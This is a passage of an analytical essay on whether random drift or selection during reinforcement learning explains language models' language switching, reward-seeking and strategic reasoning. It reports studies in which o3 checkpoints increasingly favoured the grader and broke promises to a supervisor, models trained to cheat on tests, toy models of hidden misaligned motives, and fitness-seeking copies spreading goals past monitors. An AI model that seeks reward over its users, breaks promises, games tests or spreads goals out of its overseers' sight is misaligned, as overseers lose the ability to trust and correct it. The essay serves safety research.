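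Llama-3.2-3B switched to English far too fast for neutral drift at the rates in the earlier examples. When it trained on Ukrainian problems, the English share of its words rose from 16.0% to 96.8%, or about 5 logits, mostly between steps 100 and 250. With η = 0.1 and 16 rollouts per step, the one-logit formula gives a spread of at most 0.15 logits over 150 steps.

The model shifted towards English because it was more accurate in English. In one example, it got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it in English at step 200. Successes like this reinforce English. Plain gradient training tends to favour the more common of two equally good options, which would have worked against the switch because English was uncommon at the start.

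Harder problems strengthened this selection. After 2,000 steps on Korean school problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on a separate set of competition problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The starting mix of languages also mattered. OLMo2, trained mostly on English, switched to English on problems in all five languages, while the two more multilingual models kept using Chinese and Japanese on problems in those languages.

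A reward for staying in the prompt's language almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run, but it modestly reduced accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite a similar reduction for DeepSeek-R1. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which such a reward restored the original language without reducing accuracy. By 1a3orn's test, this result is what neutral drift predicts. It doesn't rule out selection, though, because English may have helped early in training, and the model may later have learned to reason equally well in the original language.

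### How much neutral drift can explain

Neutral drift could explain some differences in wording between runs, but it is a poor explanation for very large changes. A rare word that becomes 8,344 times as common, as "marinade" did, gains about 9 logits. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million trait that shares weights with a common one, the spread was at most 0.6 logits over 10,000 steps. If loops repeat "marinade" 20 times in each trace that contains it, they account for about 3 of the 9 logits, and the remaining 6 are still ten times that spread.

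These numbers depend on the effective η, which nobody has published for o3, and the comparison is with human text rather than an earlier checkpoint. Even so, a gap that large suggests a consistent push in one direction, such as hitchhiking or the model's tendency to repeat words it has just written. Chance may decide which word first becomes more common, but once that word regularly accompanies successful reasoning, its further rise is due to selection.

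Neutral drift is more plausible when two wordings are equally common and equally useful. The earlier examples suggest that the frequency of such a wording would typically shift by a few percentage points over a long run, and by more if the wording suits only a narrow kind of problem. Many such shifts could give each run a recognisable style. But a trace becomes illegible only when many words move far from their usual meaning or grammar, and independent random changes of this size would leave most words close to their original usage.

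## Whether undirected drift can build strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning has several parts that must fit together, unlike a surface habit such as writing "wait". The idea that neutral drift could produce it covers three different claims:

- Drift creates the structure. Random pushes assemble reasoning that the model could not do before.
- Drift brings out the structure. The model can already reason this way, and random pushes make it do so more often.
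- Drift starts a process that selection finishes. Random pushes take the reasoning to a point where it affects reward, and reward does the rest.

Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another. For example, the gains from random rewards support the claim that noise can bring out an existing ability, but not the claim that noise can create a new one.

### A trait at one in a million

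Suppose strategic reasoning appears in one rollout in a million. With N = 1,024 rollouts per step, a run of 10,000 steps generates about 10 million rollouts, so the trait appears about ten times. In the one-logit model with η = 0.1, each appearance moves the trait's logit by roughly η/N, or 0.0001, up if the rollout scored well and down if it scored badly. Ten moves in random directions typically add up to 0.0003 logits. The trait would have to gain 13.8 logits to reach 50%. Even if all ten rollouts scored well, it would gain only about 0.001.

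Longer training adds little drift. Typical drift would take about 100 billion steps to reach one logit, and a drift of that size would raise the trait's frequency from one in a million to less than three in a million. Smaller batches make each push larger, but the trait appears less often. With 16 rollouts per step, it would never appear in about 85% of runs.

This calculation treats strategic reasoning as a single habit the model can already perform. If the reasoning instead requires combining several habits, drift is less likely to produce it. Suppose it needs five habits, and each has a 10% chance of drifting to a high level during a run. If the habits drift independently, all five reach that level in an average of one run out of 100,000.

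Ten per cent is also a generous estimate. With N = 16, a habit that starts at 50% has roughly a 10% chance of ending above 83%. A habit that starts at 1% would have to drift almost ten standard deviations to reach 10%.

The parts of strategic reasoning also have to be present at the same time. Selection preserves a part that helps a little while the others develop, but drift does not. A model that happens to start thinking about its graders gains no reward by doing so, and the habit can fade before the model connects graders with a goal. Even when all five habits are common, they don't by themselves make an organised argument, since a trace can mention graders, future training and a goal without drawing any conclusion from them.

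Shared weights weaken both calculations. In the earlier example, noise from one common habit raised the rare trait's spread from 0.0003 to 0.08 logits with N = 1,024 and to 0.6 with N = 16. Many common habits could contribute, and if they were independent and equally influential, about 490 of them would bring 13.8 logits within one standard deviation at N = 16, and about 31,000 would do so at N = 1,024. A large network may have that many, so the one-logit figure doesn't prove that drift is harmless. But noise on that scale would move many other rare traits as far as strategic reasoning, and most of the resulting changes would probably look like damage.

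Sharing matters even more for the five habits, because it can make them become common together. If one habit has a 10% chance of becoming common and each of the others then has a 50% chance, all five become common in about one run in 160. If a single direction in the weights controls all five, the chance is 10%. But in that case the model already contains the organised reasoning, and drift has only made it more frequent.

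### Reasoning the model already has

Pretraining makes that case plausible because models learn from a great deal of human writing about exams, employers, spies and AI training, in which the parts of strategic reasoning are already connected.

The starting frequency may also be far above one in a million. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities. Two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. The paper also cites a report from Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

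A trait that starts at 5% would typically end between 4.7% and 5.3% after 10,000 steps of drift with N = 1,024, or between 3.0% and 8.3% with N = 16. It would be about as likely to fall as to rise. Noise moved arithmetic accuracy much further in the random-reward experiments, but those runs used only four rollouts per update.

Strategic reasoning is much easier to bring out than to create, but in a large run a sizeable increase still requires more than neutral drift. Reasoning about graders is also not the same as having a plan. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who first saw o3's reasoning were often less concerned because they considered it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". That term describes a model that tries to score highly on the current task, regardless of what happens afterwards.

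### How far drift must go before selection takes over

Drift may not have to carry the reasoning all the way. If strategic reasoning earns more reward once the model does it well, drift only has to take it far enough for selection to act. For a trait with a constant selective advantage g and a starting logit of −L, the one-logit model gives the number of steps that selection alone needs to reach 50%:

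T = 2(L + sinh L) / (ηg)

For a rare trait at frequency p, this is close to 1/(ηgp). A trait ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long.

| Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50%, g = 1 | Steps to reach 50%, g = 0.1 | Typical drift in 10,000 steps, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 1,300 | 0.09 logits |
| 1% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 0.03 logits |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 logits |
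| One in a million | 10 million | 100 million | 0.0003 logits |

A g of 1 is a very large advantage. If half of all rollouts succeed, it means that rollouts with the trait succeed 50 percentage points more often than the rest. Even then, the trait must start near 0.1% of rollouts for selection to finish within 10,000 steps. If it starts at one in a million, drift would first have to raise it by 6.9 logits, more than ten times the largest spread in the shared-weight example. Drift has less to cover if the trait solves problems that the model otherwise almost always fails. A trait that always succeeds on problems with a 1% success rate has a g of about 10, so selection could take over at 0.01%, but drift would still have to raise the trait by 4.6 logits from one in a million.

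Luck matters more for a trait that is already near the threshold. The time the trait needs to take over is proportional to 1/p, so a chance gain of 0.6 logits cuts that time by almost half, and an equal loss nearly doubles it. In a run of fixed length, this can determine whether the trait takes over before training ends.

The trait may not drift neutrally on its way to the threshold either. Reasoning about training uses up tokens, and a clumsy guess about the grader may lower the score. For a trait at 1%, a g of only −0.01 lowers the logit by 0.10 over 10,000 steps, about three times the typical drift with N = 1,024.

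### What happens when a useful action is rare

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer in time, then ran GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each.

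In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch under any of the nine test rules, and in 53 it learned to switch under all nine. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general skill that it could apply to rules it had not practiced.

The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. Runs with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of taking off, while those with 10 had a one in ten chance and those with 80 had a nine in ten chance. Near the threshold, one run could take off while another with the same settings did not.

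When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. The action also lost between a quarter and a half of its small initial probability, because the key kept earning rewards and each increase in the key's probability partly reduced the hammer's. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, so rarity had delayed selection but not ruled it out.

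In the one-logit model, a trait that stayed at its starting frequency would appear about N/(ηg) times in the steps selection needs to take over, however rare it was. With N = 1,024, η = 0.1 and g = 1, that is about 10,000 appearances, compared with 35 successful groups in the puzzle. The puzzle models evidently learned far more from each success. The number of successful groups also depends on the training recipe, and lower learning rates raised it two- to threefold.

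If a large model had a threshold as low as 35, rarity would be much weaker protection than the one-logit calculation suggests. A one-in-a-million trait that always won would appear about ten times in the example run, and it would spread in perhaps one run in ten. In a run of 100 million rollouts, it would appear about 100 times and spread in most runs. But such a trait must reliably win where other attempts fail, so selection would favor it from the first success. A neutral trait is pushed down as much as up, however often it appears.

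### Toy models of reward-seeking and hidden motives

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, examines whether reward-seeking would help in this way. It defines reward-seeking loosely as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and acting on the result. Each rollout in the toy model uses either reasoning about reward or a local skill suited to the task, and both improve with use.

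With a single kind of task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better than the task-specific skill from the start, or improves fast enough to overtake it. With many kinds of task, it has a further advantage if skill at working out what a grader wants carries over between tasks better than task-specific tricks do. More diverse training can then make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. In the simulations, the diversity required rises as the starting probability falls, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, is one way to test such arguments quantitatively.

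The equations contain no sampling noise, so reward-seeking wins in them by selection alone. Noise could still matter in a real run if the model gets better at a route by using it. A chance early increase in use could then give the route an advantage it lacked at first, and selection would replace drift without any change in the reward function.

The result depends on strong assumptions, several of which are described in the post as unrealistic. It assumes that every rollout belongs to only one route, and that improving at the task by one route doesn't help the other. One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on skills specific to each environment. A model that knows a grader rewards working code must still be able to write it, and once it can, reasoning about the grader may take extra computation without helping.

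Two motives could also earn exactly the same reward. The research group Geodesic modelled a policy with three motives: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that matches the aligned one in training but behaves differently elsewhere. In the related simulations with sampling noise, two equally rewarded options started out equally likely. One gained an early lead by chance, and training then widened it, because plain gradient updates strengthen the more common option more. The final results varied less between runs with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

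How much this feedback adds follows from the average update. Let Δ be the total rise in the logit of the success rate. A small difference between the logits of two equally rewarded motives grows by a factor of

e^(Δ/3)

If the success rate rises from 10% to 90%, Δ is 4.4 and an early difference grows about 4.3 times, so a lead of 0.1 logits becomes 0.43. The feedback weakens as failures become rarer.

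The same feedback works against a motive that starts out rare. If the misaligned motive starts far less common than the aligned one, a rise in success from 10% to 90% cuts the ratio of misaligned to aligned by a factor of nine. The toy model therefore supports a takeover by chance only when the two motives start about equally common. This result also depends on the choice of parameters, because the natural gradient would preserve the ratio on average.

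Geodesic's example with unequal rewards better illustrates how drift gives way to selection. In it, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. From some starting points, following the average gradient leads to honest work within the length of the simulation, but noisy runs sometimes sample cheating early and learn that instead. With enough further training, following the average gradient also leads to cheating. Chance therefore affects when the higher-reward behaviour takes over, and if a run stops early, that timing can determine which behaviour the developer's released model has.

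### Neutral steps that build complexity

In biology, neutral steps can build complex systems. Arlin Stoltzfus set out the theory of constructive neutral evolution in 1999. Suppose component A does a job alone, and component B happens to be able to compensate for a fault in A. While B is present, a mutation that damages A does no harm, so it can spread by drift. The cell then needs both components. Since there are usually more ways to damage A further than to repair it, the dependence tends to persist and grow.

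One example is a proton pump in fungi. A ring in the pump contains three kinds of protein, while the ancestral ring had two. A gene duplicated and each copy lost the ability to fill some positions in the ring, so the pump came to need both copies without gaining a new function.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a model can choose the format of an answer either by reading the instructions or by guessing what the grader wants. While either method is enough, the habit of reading the instructions could fade without lowering reward. The model would then need to guess, and reward would preserve the guessing, even though neither learning to guess nor losing the habit of reading had raised reward. This is an exception to the argument that nothing keeps neutral parts in place.

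But the fungal pump already worked before it became more complex, and the model in this example could already guess what a grader wanted. The neutral steps made an existing ability indispensable, but they did not supply a goal or teach the model to plan. Biological lineages also have vast numbers of generations and can lose a gene for good. Under the plain logit rule, no habit disappears completely, and with N = 1,024 a common habit's frequency typically moves by only four percentage points in 10,000 steps. Constructive neutral evolution therefore makes it more plausible that drift could entrench parts of strategic reasoning, but a training run gives drift little time to assemble the whole.

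### A goal that arises once and spreads

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a route that doesn't require strategic reasoning to become common in training. It considers models whose main goal is to score well or otherwise do well in selection. Many copies of such a model run during deployment, and one might adopt an ambitious long-term goal by chance. If that copy could pass the goal on through memory files, chat channels or weight updates, the goal might need to arise only once to spread.

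Low frequency offers little protection across many conversations. An event that happens in one conversation in a million has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million conversations, and is almost certain to happen in ten million. Sampling a rare output is different from drift, because it doesn't require any change in the weights. Drift in training could only change how often such outputs occur. For instance, a shift of 0.6 logits would multiply or divide their frequency by about 1.8.

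How readily a goal spreads between copies matters much more. If each affected copy passes the goal to fewer than one other on average, the chain dies out. If it passes the goal to 1.5 others on average, with the number varying at random, a single case has about a 58% chance of starting a chain that keeps growing. Goals that spread well would then displace others, which is again selection. Redwood Research argues that ambitious goals would have an advantage because they give a copy a reason to recruit others, while a model that only wants reward on its current task has less reason to.

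The post proposes safeguards that include limits on communication that people can't read, monitors that keep no memory between uses, and alignment checks throughout deployment. It also suggests a test in which attackers control only a small share of a model's actions and try to spread a harmful goal. The post is openly speculative. Its real-world precedent is a period when Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, an example of a persona spreading through public text. For an organised plan to spread this way, its parts would have to stay intact as it was copied.

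### Will AI systems drift into misalignment?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal address the broader question in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They hypothesize that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, a special arrangement that random changes tend to undo.

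Clymer and colleagues also give the main objection, which is that a model that is misaligned but passes every test is in a special arrangement too, so random changes have no obvious reason to lead there. The hypothesis needs an asymmetry, such as far more possible sets of weights with hidden misalignment than with alignment. The argument that this asymmetry exists is known as the counting argument, and Clymer and colleagues knew of no empirical test of its claims about weights. Even if it is correct, it describes where a very long random walk would tend to end. It doesn't show that a training run would get there, or that the nearest misaligned weights would contain organised reasoning.

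A commenter suggested that if random changes damage the fine-tuning that made a model behave well, the model would by default become more like its base model. That could produce incoherent bad behaviour without producing a misaligned goal.

Clymer and colleagues used two toy models to study how fast agents drift. One simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how quickly they drifted and how easy their misalignment was to detect. Removing misaligned agents also removed those that drifted fastest, so the share of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of selection steps. When fewer agents started with a drift rate near zero, more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

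The other model used gradient descent on four numbers, including the system's alignment and the bias of a misalignment detector. Noise and repeated corrections both made the detector less reliable, which allowed misalignment to grow. A small penalty for distorting the detector prevented this. But the main simulation also included a small penalty on alignment, so misalignment had a selective advantage and its growth was not neutral drift.

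Clymer and colleagues' experiment with real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned models and then gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves, such as whether to mislead legislators about off-switches for AI. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed little. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning appeared mostly benign although its developers had not trained it to be harmless or honest. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, but may fit more capable ones better.

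The same commenter objected to calling misalignment "drift" when it comes from training on task success. Such training rewards something other than alignment, so a model that becomes misaligned has responded to its reward. The objection is right if "drift" means neutral drift. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can reduce neutral drift with larger batches and a suitable learning rate, but selection continues until someone changes what the training rewards.

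### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Researchers have measured reward-seeking more directly over a large training run than any other part of strategic reasoning. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their measurement doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

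To measure it, they changed those beliefs. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents that described conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a coding style f, such as double quotes, while a rival authority preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, then

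grader gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(rival prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The two must conflict, because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints of o3 from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

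They found a larger change in an honesty test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 logits, whereas a common trait drifts by about 0.16 logits in the example with 10,000 steps and N = 1,024. This comparison is rough because the effective η of the o3 run is unpublished, but the change would be very large for neutral drift.

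The comparison between authorities also favours selection over drift. There is no obvious reason for noise to change the model's response to the grader much more than its response to users or leadership. Training that rewards exploiting a grader shifts the model's behaviour in the same direction. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average grader gap for one coding style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on its tests.

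Still, the o3 result comes from one run. Højmark and colleagues estimate a probability of 1.000 that the average grader gap increased, but this accounts only for sampling error in the evaluations, not for chance differences between training runs. The result is strong evidence that the gap rose in this run but weak evidence about what another seed would do, because all fourteen evaluations tested the same checkpoints. The gap rose clearly on two of the four main evaluations, and results on the other two were mixed.

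vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the increase. A rise in only one of the two models would fit drift, which can move separate runs in different directions. It would also fit selection that depends on the training setup, since the developers may have used different tasks, amounts of training and graders. These explanations are hard to separate with one run of each model.

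Reinforcement learning did seem to change a related trait in the Olmo family. The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The only difference between them was that the later version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, during which the model's written remarks about being in a test became roughly twice as frequent. A model may therefore become more aware of tests without becoming more inclined to side with the grader.

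Repeating the o3 run with several seeds would give a clearer answer. If reward-seeking rose in nearly all of them, neutral drift could explain differences in the size and timing of the rise, but not its direction. It would still be unclear where the reasoning came from, since the early checkpoint already responded slightly to the grader and selection could have amplified something from pretraining. If the results varied widely and some runs became less reward-seeking, luck would be a serious explanation for the original rise, and that rise would be a poor basis for predicting how the next model will behave.
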